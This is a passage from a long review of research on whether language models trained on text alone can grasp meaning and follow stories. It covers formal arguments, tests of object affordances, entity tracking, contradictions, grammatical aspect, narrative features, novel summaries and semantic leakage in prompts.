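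- The training data contain only form. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from photographs, from interaction or from labels that say how two texts are related.
- Form carries too little trace of people's intents for a learner to reconstruct them. The octopus story illustrates this assumption but does not prove it.

The second assumption no longer fits many leading models. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They consider the request absurd, since nothing in the data shows what running a program does. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which are short checks of what a piece of code should produce, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding. Developers now go further and train models by rewarding them for code that passes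 such tests when a computer runs it.

For stories, the third assumption matters most. The octopus fails on the catapult because it cannot pick out a coconut or a rope, but nobody can pick out Jack's giant either. Bender and Koller allow that an intent may concern a hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so a fairy tale has meaning by their definition, and most of what a reader needs to know about that world is in the text. An octopus that had intercepted thousands of stories might work out that the thief runs from the owner without knowing what a harp looks like. Whether it could do so depends on how much the patterns in text reveal about the situations the text describes.

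### What a learner cannot find out

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) treats part of this question mathematically. It gives an imaginary learner more help than any text could provide. The learner can submit two expressions and a context to an infallible source, which reports whether the two have the same value in that context. For example, it can check whether "2 + 2" equals "4". The source stands in for everything that true statements in text might reveal. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions so that equal ones can always be identified, even if it does not know what a number is.

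This is always possible in languages where an expression has the same value in every context, as in plain arithmetic. To label an expression, the learner can go through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order until it reaches one that the source identifies as equal to the expression. That string's position in the order becomes the label, so two expressions have the same label exactly when they are equal.

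The researchers then constructed a set of languages for which no method works. Each has a secret number, M, which may be infinite. A program in the language contains a finite number, n, and a command that returns "true" if n is less than M. The learner has to determine whether the command always means the same as "true", which is the case only if M is infinite. Suppose it tries n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and gets "true" each time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. However many numbers the learner tries, some finite M just above the largest would have given the same results.

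The proof is correct, but its conditions are strict. The learner must never make a mistake and must stop after a finite number of questions, and the secret number has no upper limit. If n has a known maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. A learner who knows M can handle all the programs even though the command's value changes with n, so context is not the whole problem. A person given only the same answers could not find M either.

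Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. They point out that pronouns, like variables in a program, take different values in different contexts. In a story, "he" may be Jack in one sentence and the giant in the next. The result therefore seems relevant to stories, though a reader does not need to resolve every possible "he" without error, and a story usually has a handful of candidates instead of infinitely many.

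### Recovering entailment from probabilities

A year later, a partly overlapping team obtained a positive result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that entailment can be recovered from perfect knowledge of how probable texts are, provided that their writers behave in certain ways.

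In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x)

Suppose, for example, that John has zero, one or two cats, each with probability 1/3. A speaker who knows the number can only say "John has at least one cat", say "John has at least two cats", or stop.

| John's cats | What the speaker can truthfully do | Probability of each |
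|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop | 1 |
| 1 | say "at least one", stop | 1/2 |
| 2 | say "at least one", say "at least two", stop | 1/3 |

The text "at least two, at least one" can occur only if John has two cats, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.04. The text "at least two, at least two" has the same probability, so having two cats entails having one. The text "at least one, at least two" also has a probability of about 0.04, but "at least one, at least one" can occur if John has either one cat or two. Its probability is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9), or about 0.12. These two probabilities differ, so having one cat does not entail having two. Someone who had never seen a cat could reach both conclusions from the probabilities alone.

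Real speakers seldom repeat themselves or choose truths at random. The second version of the proof therefore assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. Here x entails y exactly when

P(x followed by y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y followed by y) / P(y, then stop)

If y tells the listener nothing new after x, then adding it is as pointless as saying y twice.

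Both versions need an ideal model. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to test four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many to test ten-word sentences. A model can estimate the probability of texts that were not in its training data, and simple models trained on artificial Gricean text yielded entailments to some extent. However, the researchers doubted that the neural models of 2022 were accurate enough on rare sentences for this to work in ordinary English.

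The two proofs do not contradict each other, because the earlier one requires a perfect learner to handle unlimited hidden information, while the later one assumes perfect probabilities and cooperative speakers. The later proof undermines the claim that form can contain no information about meaning. It does not extend to stories, because entailment concerns which sentences must be true together, not which event led to which.

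### Why prediction rewards keeping track

The 2022 proof treats every text as the work of someone with a particular state of affairs in mind. The same idea supports a more general argument, and the best one for thinking that text alone could be enough. People write stories, reports and letters about events, and those events influence which words come next. A program that predicts the words well therefore benefits from working out the events. In symbols,

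P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next word | text, s)

where s runs over the situations the writer might have in mind. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. It says that the best possible prediction is the same as one made by estimating which situation the text describes and then asking what a writer would say about it.

Suppose Mia leaves a letter in the desk and goes out, and Tom moves it to the piano. In one version of the story he tells her, and in another he tells nobody. Both end with "Mia came home and looked for the letter in the", and the next word should be "piano" in the first version and "desk" in the second. A predictor that registers only that the desk and the piano were mentioned can only guess between them. One that tracks what Mia knows can favour the right word, and training rewards this whenever a text contains a similar case.

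Limited memory also pushes models to represent what a text is about. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. A model that cannot store every sonnet or physics textbook has to guess the missing words some other way, and such a representation helps it guess.

This does not prove that a given model has learned to track events. The formula describes an ideal predictor, whereas a real model has limited size and data, and its training may produce something worse. Following a story also improves prediction much less than knowing which words are common, as the figures from Michaelov and colleagues showed. And a simpler method often predicts the next word just as well. Søgaard imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and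 the other because it has linked them with Benny. Since their predictions are the same, training on that sentence would not favour either model.

Shortcuts of this kind have misled researchers before. Bender and Koller describe a 2019 study by Niven and Kao of BERT, an early Google model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When Niven and Kao added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that individual words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

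Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, give another reason not to infer understanding from fluency. They separate formal competence (knowing how words combine) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world, which includes keeping track of situations). In people, the two depend on different parts of the brain. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. The researchers conclude that a model can master formal competence by predicting words, but won't necessarily master functional competence that way. They also note that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can pick up some of it from text. A neural network need not be organised like a human brain, and the uneven results they report for models date from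 2024 or earlier. Their distinction still explains why a fluent story is poor evidence that its author kept track of the plot.

### The distributional paradox

Models that learn only from text have long done better on questions of meaning than their critics' arguments suggest. In 1997 Landauer and Dumais tested latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word appears in each document and compresses the resulting table. It answered 64.4% of the synonym questions from an English examination correctly, about as many as foreign applicants to American universities. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, call this the distributional paradox, because these models capture a great deal of human meaning without the senses and bodies that seem essential to it.

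They illustrate the difficulty with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's image of a merry-go-round, in which words lead only to other words. Someone who knew only word2vec's vectors and heard "Look, a cat!" could find that the word nearest to "cat" is "cats". The words nearest to "cats" include "felines", whose neighbours lead back to "cats". The search would never help the person find the animal.

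They solve this by separating two things that people call meaning. One is the knowledge in a person's head, including memories of fur and scratches. The other is a community's shared pattern of using a word, which lets its members communicate although their memories differ. Distributional models capture the shared pattern, and work well because generations of speakers with bodies and purposes have shaped it. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen compare such a model to a theory of aerodynamics, which can help someone understand an aeroplane without describing how its designers worked.

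This is a plausible account of why word vectors are useful, but it helps less with stories. It relies on the philosopher Peter Strawson's distinction between the meaning of an expression, which he took to be a set of general directions for using it, and referring, which a person does on a particular occasion. The general directions for "he" are the same in every book, but a reader has to work out from the page that "he" is the giant.

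Some claims that language models contain "world models" have a similar gap. Søgaard uses the term for a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations, such as a car being a kind of vehicle. He argues that models have one, partly because the vectors for different languages form such similar shapes that a program can match their words without a dictionary. This is good evidence of knowledge that holds across many texts, but a situation model records what happened in a particular text, such as who took the car and why.

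### Reference without a body

Some philosophers think that a text-only model can refer to things it has never perceived, as people do. A student who says "Aristotle" refers to a man who died over 2,300 years ago, through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to him. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière apply a related idea to language models. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider referential grounding the most important. They hold that some models trained only on language achieve it through their causal and historical relations to the world. They think training on human feedback strengthens this grounding, but accept that a model can achieve it without such training in limited domains. They take no position on whether such a model understands anything.

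Søgaard takes them to restrict reference to chatbots trained on feedback, and objects that this leads to absurd results. Suppose a model is already so good that the feedback changes none of its parameters. The versions before and after feedback are then identical, but on this view only the second refers to anything, and the same goes for every copy that people download. The objection works against a strict rule about feedback, but less well against a view that allows exceptions. In either case, a causal history connecting the name "Napoleon" to the man does not help a model work out who betrayed whom in a novel about him.

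Experiments can test the narrower question of whether a network trained only to predict the next token will learn to connect words with descriptions or pictures of what is going on around the speaker. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes about the scene, such as that a child takes a book from its mother. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for when it appears in a note and one for when somebody says it. The two codes for "book" therefore had no more in common than the codes for "book" and "horse".

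The researchers trained several kinds of network from scratch and tested them on 100 common nouns. In one test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this book". The researchers measured the network's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word. They then replaced the book in the note with each of the other 99 nouns and measured again. The average difference shows how much the matching object helps the network predict the word.

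In transformers, the benefit grew throughout training. Early on, it was largest for words whose two codes had often appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens, but this relationship later weakened. Mamba-2, a newer design without attention, showed the same pattern. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks like Elman's but more elaborate, gained little from the matching object, although their small benefit followed co-occurrence more and more closely.

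The researchers also found attention heads that carried information from the object in the note to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. In a 12-layer transformer after 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised the surprise from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76, so the heads the researchers found do contribute to the prediction.

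This is strong evidence that the networks learned to use links between two sets of codes without explicit information that the sets were related. The evidence that the links go beyond co-occurrence is weaker. Counting shared stretches of 512 tokens is a crude measure, and a finer one might have explained more. The relationship could also have weakened because the most common pairs had little room to improve while the rarer ones were catching up. In that case, co-occurrence would still have driven the learning.

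The notes about the scene are text, so the main experiment connects words to other words. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols. To get closer to perception, they repeated it with photographs, which a separate vision network had converted into vectors without using any language. The effect was somewhat smaller but followed the same course. They also found heads that behaved similarly in LLaVA, a full-sized model that handles images, but did not test systematically what those heads do. In all these tests, the model has to supply a single noun that matches an object in view, so it could pass without knowing what happened to the object or why.

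## Tests of story understanding in language models

Finding out what existing programs have learned from text requires testing them, because arguments about what a program could learn can't establish this. Psychologists were already running such tests in 2000, when the programs did little more than count words. The early tests covered what people can do with everyday objects, which a reader has to know to follow almost any story. More recent tests cover events, such as where an object is after somebody moves it, or whether a character's actions fit what came before.

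### Improvised uses of objects

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, argued that word vectors cannot capture the meaning of a new situation, because the vectors are not connected to perception or action. Readers understand at once when a character without a towel dries his feet on his shirt, but they are baffled if he uses his glasses. The difference lies in the objects' affordances, the term psychologists use for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular body. A chair, for example, affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant.

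They wrote 18 short scenarios, each in three versions. In one scenario, Marissa goes camping without her pillow and makes a substitute by filling an old sweater. Students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (nonsense) to 7. For comparison, the researchers used vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), the program that had done well on synonym questions, to calculate the cosine between the vectors for key words, such as "pillow" and "leaves".

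| Kind of use | Filling for the sweater | Average cosine | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | clothes | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Unusual but workable | leaves | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Absurd | water | 0.06 | 1.31 |

LSA did not distinguish the workable uses from the absurd ones, although the students found the difference obvious. In a second experiment, the same object was sensible in one sentence and absurd in another. Kate can poke a broom upwards to get gum off a ceiling tile but not a floor tile, and she can kneel down to scrape beer stains off a floor tile but not a ceiling tile. LSA represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors, so such a swap hardly changes the result. The cosine with the opening sentence was 0.31 for the sensible versions and 0.30 for the absurd ones.

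Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences by working out which actions are physically possible. But they chose their scenarios because LSA's figures for them were nearly equal. Their experiments therefore show that LSA failed to capture something important, but not whether a better system could learn it from text.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same 18 scenarios to three transformers and measured the surprisal of each object. Absurd objects had reliably higher surprisal than workable ones in GPT-3, which had far more parameters and training text, but not in BERT or RoBERTa. GPT-3's surprisal was not reliably lower for the usual object than for the workable one. A pure word associator would show the opposite pattern, separating the towel from the shirt but not the shirt from the glasses.

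The researchers then collected new ratings from 123 students. Whether a use was workable or absurd explained 34% of the variation in these ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13%. The model had evidently learned only part of what people know about objects, and the missing part may concern how things look and feel. In 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones added this kind of information, collected from people, to word vectors, which then ranked the three kinds of use in the same order as people did.

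*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes a more demanding test, in which the best answer is an object that can do the job rather than one associated with it. In each of 20 problems, the model must choose a replacement for a missing tool. For example, the choices for sweeping a floor without a broom are a bucket, laundry detergent, a vase and a wig. The bucket and the detergent are associated with brooms, but the wig is the best tool because its hair can work like bristles. A harder version of each problem has nine choices.

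| | Four choices | Nine choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each choice first | 86% | – |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 35% |

Guessing would give 25% and 11%. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig in ten attempts, and objected that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose it every time. Both models did very badly when they had to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They usually picked a peeler, whereas 80% of people picked a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people know from handling rulers that the edge is thin and hard enough to cut a soft vegetable.

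All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest scored almost as well as people. GPT-4o's score is good evidence that a model can set aside a strong association when the task requires it. Its training included images, though, so the score doesn't show that a model can learn to do this from text alone.

### Objects that change places

A model could correctly describe what wigs are for and still give the wrong answer about who is wearing one after it changes hands in a story. Researchers call the ability to follow such changes entity tracking. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published a test of this ability that uses seven numbered boxes. In a shortened example, the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1 and the jar is in Box 2. Somebody puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model then has to complete "Box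 1 contains the". The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the early results on this test as better than trivial but limited, and report that training on program code helps considerably. They also build on several studies of how models find the contents of a box when nothing moves, as when a text states that the peach is in Box 1 and the model must later complete "Box 1 contains the".

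1. At the first "1", attention heads in the early layers register the peach's place in the list of objects.
2. At the "1" in the final sentence, heads in the middle layers find the first "1" and copy that place.
3. At the last word, "the", other heads in the middle layers copy the place from the "1" just before it.
4. Heads in the later layers find the object at that place and raise its probability.

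The heads in steps 2 and 3 pass on a position in the list rather than the identity of the peach. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a second text with different objects in a different order. The model then named the object at the copied position in the first text. Other work from 2025 found that models combine position with at least two further signals. Word association in the training text can't explain any of this, because peaches have no particular connection with Box 1.

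Tang and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of the boxes' contents when they change. The model might update a record of every box as it processes the text, or it might gather the relevant information only when it reaches the question. To find out which, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations, and applied them to the last word before the answer in CodeLlama 13B, a model specialised in code.

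One set of probes predicted the location of every object in the text, with less than 30% accuracy, against about 12% by chance. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about, with almost 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The researchers also looked for intermediate states, such as the contents of Box 1 before the apple arrived, both at earlier points in the text and in successive layers, but found no sign that the model worked through the changes in order.

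Human readers seem to update their model of a story as they read. If narrative grounding requires a continuously maintained representation, these results are evidence against it, although a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form. But a transformer needs a running record less than a person does, because attention can reach every earlier word when it answers. Other researchers trained much smaller transformers specifically on sequences of changes, and these models learned to combine the changes layer by layer, so the transformer design does not rule this out.

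Models have a more serious weakness in handling removal. After an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2, the model in effect marks the word "jar" as removed, without tying the mark to Box 2. Erasing the mark at "jar" made the model list the jar again, while erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect. This shortcut gives the right answer in Kim and Schuster's test because every object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted where it would fail and wrote 300 new texts for each case. The table gives the proportion in which the model wrongly left the object out.

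| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and only the one in Box 0 is removed | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and then put into Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is odd enough that a reader might suspect the writer made a mistake, but the other two are ordinary. Erasing the mark corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two situations, but only 24% and 50% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

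These errors are predictable, as step 5 of the argument requires, but step 5 implies that the output would drift towards words that usually occur with "hat". Instead, the hat disappears because the model has applied an instruction about one box to all of them. A model can therefore go beyond word association and still have a poor method of following events.

### Contradictions in short stories

People read a sentence more slowly when it contradicts something earlier in a story, such as when Mary, a strict vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. To see whether language models respond to such contradictions, de Langis and colleagues used 25 pairs of stories. The two stories in a pair are almost identical, but in one of them an earlier passage contradicts a later sentence. Eighteen pairs came from a 2024 study of human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from the model Claude.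 They tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including two small ones that write out their reasoning before answering.

All six models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story. At the end of that sentence, probes distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, against 50% by chance. By the end of the story, their accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

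The models' own judgments were much less sensitive. The researchers asked each model to rate the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, using 30 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Consistent story | Contradictory story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 |
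| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |

The paper also reports the difference between each pair of means, but several of these differences do not match the means. Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the contradictory stories an average score above the middle of the scale. Asking the models to answer true or false to whether a story was coherent did not help. When the question was about quality instead of coherence, no model's two averages differed by more than 0.4. The written reasoning sometimes misled the models. For example, Qwen3 8B treated a character's exercising before and after his walks as a possible inconsistency.

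The probes and the ratings may give different results partly because the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples and applied them to the critical sentence, whereas a model that rates a whole story has to find the problem by itself. De Langis and colleagues add that the probes may detect surprise rather than contradiction. Good stories often contain surprising events that are consistent with the rest of the story.

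They also suggest that the results are weaker at the end of the story because the information may stay at the position of the critical sentence, where later tokens can reach it through attention, instead of being copied forward to every new word. This would fit the way models handle boxes, where they gather information only when a question requires it. But it does not explain the poor ratings, because a question about coherence requires this information.

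Word association could explain some of these results, as it could explain people's slower reading. The 25 pairs include no version in which Mary is not a vegetarian and a friend just jokes that she is, so the study cannot show whether the models connected the diet to Mary.

De Langis and colleagues also sorted the contradictions into two types. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event doesn't fit the setting, as when Tim wears old jeans to a formal restaurant. Probes were better at detecting the second type. The researchers suggest that the models rely on general knowledge about places such as restaurants and are weaker on facts that hold only within one story, such as Mary's diet.

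They found a similar difference in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On the original 18 pairs, a violation of setting raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B from 16.0 to 31.3, while a violation of character raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. Ratios are the fairer comparison because human reading time also depends on ratios of probabilities. Across the six models, the ratios show no consistent difference between the two types of violation.

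The comparison with people is even weaker. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the critical sentence in stories about settings and 1,914 in stories about traits, but the difference was not significant. These averages combine contradictory and consistent stories, so they cannot show whether one type of contradiction slows people down more than the other. The evidence that models are worse with characters than with settings rests mainly on the probes, and on only 10 pairs of one type and 15 of the other.

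### Finished and unfinished events

A story can also depend on whether an event has finished. "Lena ran down the stairs" presents the run as complete, while "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves it open. Linguists call this difference grammatical aspect. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 16 stories that linguists had written for human readers. After each story, the model judged a short statement about the result of the event, and it could also answer "both" or "can't decide".

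| Wording in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran | Lena is downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran | Lena is not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running | Lena is downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running | Lena is not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The percentages show how often models and people gave the expected answer. The expected answers for "was running" are open to question. The phrase does not rule out that Lena reached the bottom later, so a careful reader might choose "can't decide". The difference between the models and people matters more than the scores, and it is very large in the last row. The models still had difficulty when the rest of the story was removed, so the problem was the verb form, not long or complicated plots.

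Aspect also affects what people think caused a later event. In one story, Rob either washed the dishes or was washing them. Alisha then arranged flowers in a special vase, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. People were more likely to blame Rob for the noise if he was still washing the dishes. The models' answers changed in the same direction, and the larger models' answers were closer to people's. But most models named the unfinished event less often than people did. When the event was finished, about a third of people still named it, while the models named it much less often.

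In another task, the models filled in missing letters, much as A P _ _ _ could become "apple". Each partial word could be completed to fit the story's first event. The models often completed it that way immediately after the event, but did so about a third less often by the end of the story. This is weak evidence about their memory for events, because language models read tokens instead of letters and the researchers warn that attention works differently from human working memory.

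De Langis and colleagues think the models rely too heavily on typical cases. Stories usually present actions that have an endpoint as finished, so a model that follows the usual pattern will tend to treat "was running" like "ran". The argument about word association predicts this kind of mistake, in which a common pattern outweighs the wording of a particular sentence. The same models can explain grammatical aspect correctly when asked, so they have at least some of the information.

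### Parts of models that respond to stories

A model can continue a story convincingly by staying on the same subject, without keeping track of events. Cavazza (2025), in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, measured how well models stay on subject. An isotopy is a set of words running through a text that share an element of meaning, as "ship", "masts" and "seas" do in a poem about a voyage. Five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters continued 10,000 very short stories, and GPT-4o then identified the main isotopy in each completed text. On average, the isotopy covered about as much of the continuation as of the original opening.

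The models therefore stay on topic, but a system that only associated words could do this too. In one example, a beginner's landscape appears in a gallery, and the continuation mentions brushstrokes, colours and a gallery owner. The continuation would contain the same thread even if it attributed the picture to the wrong person. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, since its labels matched published analyses in only 69% of cases.

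Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked inside three older models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) for parts that stories depend on. They based their measure of how story-like a text is on David Herman's definition of narrative. The measure is the average of three scores from 1 to 5, for agency (how prominent the characters and their experiences are), the sequence of events and the imagined world.

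The most informative results concern features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

1. Run thousands of short texts of different kinds through the model and record how active each feature is.
2. Select the features whose activity rises with the story-like score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, less than 1% of the total in each case.
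3. Switch off all the selected features together, which researchers call ablation, and compare the result with switching off the same number of random features.

Ablating the selected features made story-like texts harder for the models to predict, but had much less effect on other texts. It also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally described a rider who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. After the researchers ablated only the features most closely linked to agency, it gave general advice that bicycle repair requires patience. Two other language models scored the texts, and their scores closely matched human scores on a separate set of texts.

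| Change in score | Gemma, selected features | Gemma, random features | Llama, selected features | Llama, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −1.86 | −0.36 | −1.53 | −0.06 |
| Events | −1.40 | −0.44 | −1.20 | −0.11 |
| World | −1.27 | −0.36 | −1.03 | −0.05 |

Scores on some comprehension tests also fell. On an English test where the model chooses the sensible ending for a short story, ablating the selected features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. The differences were smaller on questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blogs, at 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama. On a science quiz, Gemma scored 2.6 points higher than it did with random ablation, and Llama 0.3 points lower.

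This is strong evidence that the selected features help the models process and write stories, but weaker evidence that they represent who did what, when and why. Story-like texts differ from explanations in many superficial ways, including their names, verbs and sentence lengths, and the selection method would pick up features for any of these. According to automatically generated descriptions, some of the selected features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, and one of these had a correlation of 0.86 with the story-like score. A model that became worse at predicting narrative prose would probably also become worse at choosing story endings, whether or not it had ever represented the plot.

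The features also do not divide neatly into Herman's categories. Ablating those linked to agency lowered the score for events more than ablating those linked to events did. In Gemma, ablation also worsened story completion in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, although the researchers had selected the features using only English texts. In Llama, the decline was significant only in English.

### Whole novels and newer models

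Most of these tests use texts of a few sentences or paragraphs, and none uses a recent model. Hicke and colleagues studied much longer texts and included two of the leading models of early 2026, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had nine models summarise each of 150 English novels, which averaged about 147,000 tokens, and compared the results with the plot summaries on Wikipedia, which volunteers write and revise together.

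Another model then matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. The matches show which parts of the book the summary covers and give a score for how closely it follows the order of the chapters, where 1 means the order is exactly the same.

| Summaries by | Chapters left out | Order score | Average position in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 22% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
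| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The two leading models covered about as many chapters as the Wikipedia editors did, and far more than the small model. The table probably understates how well they perform when given a book's full text, because half of the summaries came from prompts that gave only the title and author. Across all nine models, summaries omitted 27% of chapters when the model had the full text and 42% when it did not.

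The clearest remaining difference is that models concentrate more on endings than people do. In the last column, 0 is the beginning of the book, 1 is the end, and 0.5 means an even balance. Human summaries lean slightly towards the second half, and most models lean further, especially larger models and those with the full text. This is not necessarily a fault, because the ending might matter enough to the plot to deserve the extra space.

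Hicke and colleagues examined attention in one smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on four of the novels. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the summary sentence described the most-attended chapter in 86% or 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. In *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, the figures were only 25% and 33%. The model evidently had trouble attending to the right part of a long book, but this result may not apply to GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

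Matching sentences to chapters is also a poor way to find errors in a plot summary. A sentence that names the wrong guest as the murderer could still match the chapter in which the murder happens. Completely invented events are easier to detect because they match no chapter. About 5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sentences and 6% of GPT 5.4's had no match, compared with 9% of Wikipedia's. The unmatched Wikipedia sentences often give background, such as the year in which a novel is set.

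The best models of early 2026 had roughly caught up with the Wikipedia editors on coverage of a long plot, and GPT-4o had already come within about two percentage points of people on improvised uses of objects. The remaining gap is much less certain for contradictions and unfinished events, because the models in those two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models did better on several of these tests. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, almost never lost track of the peach that somebody moved from one box to another, and it was the best of the six at rating contradictory stories. Current models would therefore probably do better than those two studies suggest, although the larger models had no clear advantage over the smaller ones on the statements about Lena.

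## Controlling output through the wording of a prompt

Writing a prompt is the simplest way to steer a model, and for most people the only one. According to step 5 of the argument, a prompt works partly through the words it contains, regardless of what its sentences mean, so the output should drift towards things that usually go with those words. Researchers have tested this with prompts that mention something irrelevant and with prompts that forbid a word. They found that the output does drift when prompts are short, even in leading models. But telling a model not to use a word works more often than it fails, which would not happen if the model only associated words.

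### Semantic leakage and the Leak-Rate

Semantic leakage occurs when a word in the prompt influences output to which it should be irrelevant. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named it in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). When they told GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, its answer was school bus driver. When they asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Words in idioms can leak too, and after a sentence in which a woman got cold feet about speaking, the model wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

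To measure leakage, they give a model two prompts, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and a control prompt without the first sentence. A program then uses embeddings to judge which of the two answers is closer in meaning to "koalas". The pair scores 1 if the answer to the koala prompt is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score, as a percentage:

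Leak-Rate = 100 × (pairs where the koala answer is closer + ½ × ties) / all pairs

If the koalas made no difference, each of the two answers would be closer to the concept half the time, so a Leak-Rate of 50% is chance. The Leak-Rate measures how often answers move towards the concept, not how far. A rate of 70% could arise if 40% of answers leaked and the other 60% were closer or further at random, so the rate is not the percentage of answers that leak.

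Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and tried them on 13 models from OpenAI and Meta. Every model had a Leak-Rate above 50%, and by one method of comparing meanings the rates ranged from 67% to 78%. In all five pairs of Llama models, the instruction-tuned version leaked more than its base version, although one of the differences was too small to be reliable. The researchers suspect this is because tuning rewards specific answers over bland ones. They also asked two people who did not know the purpose of the study to compare one Llama model's answers. Their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic methods, so the effect is real but the automatic figures are probably somewhat high.

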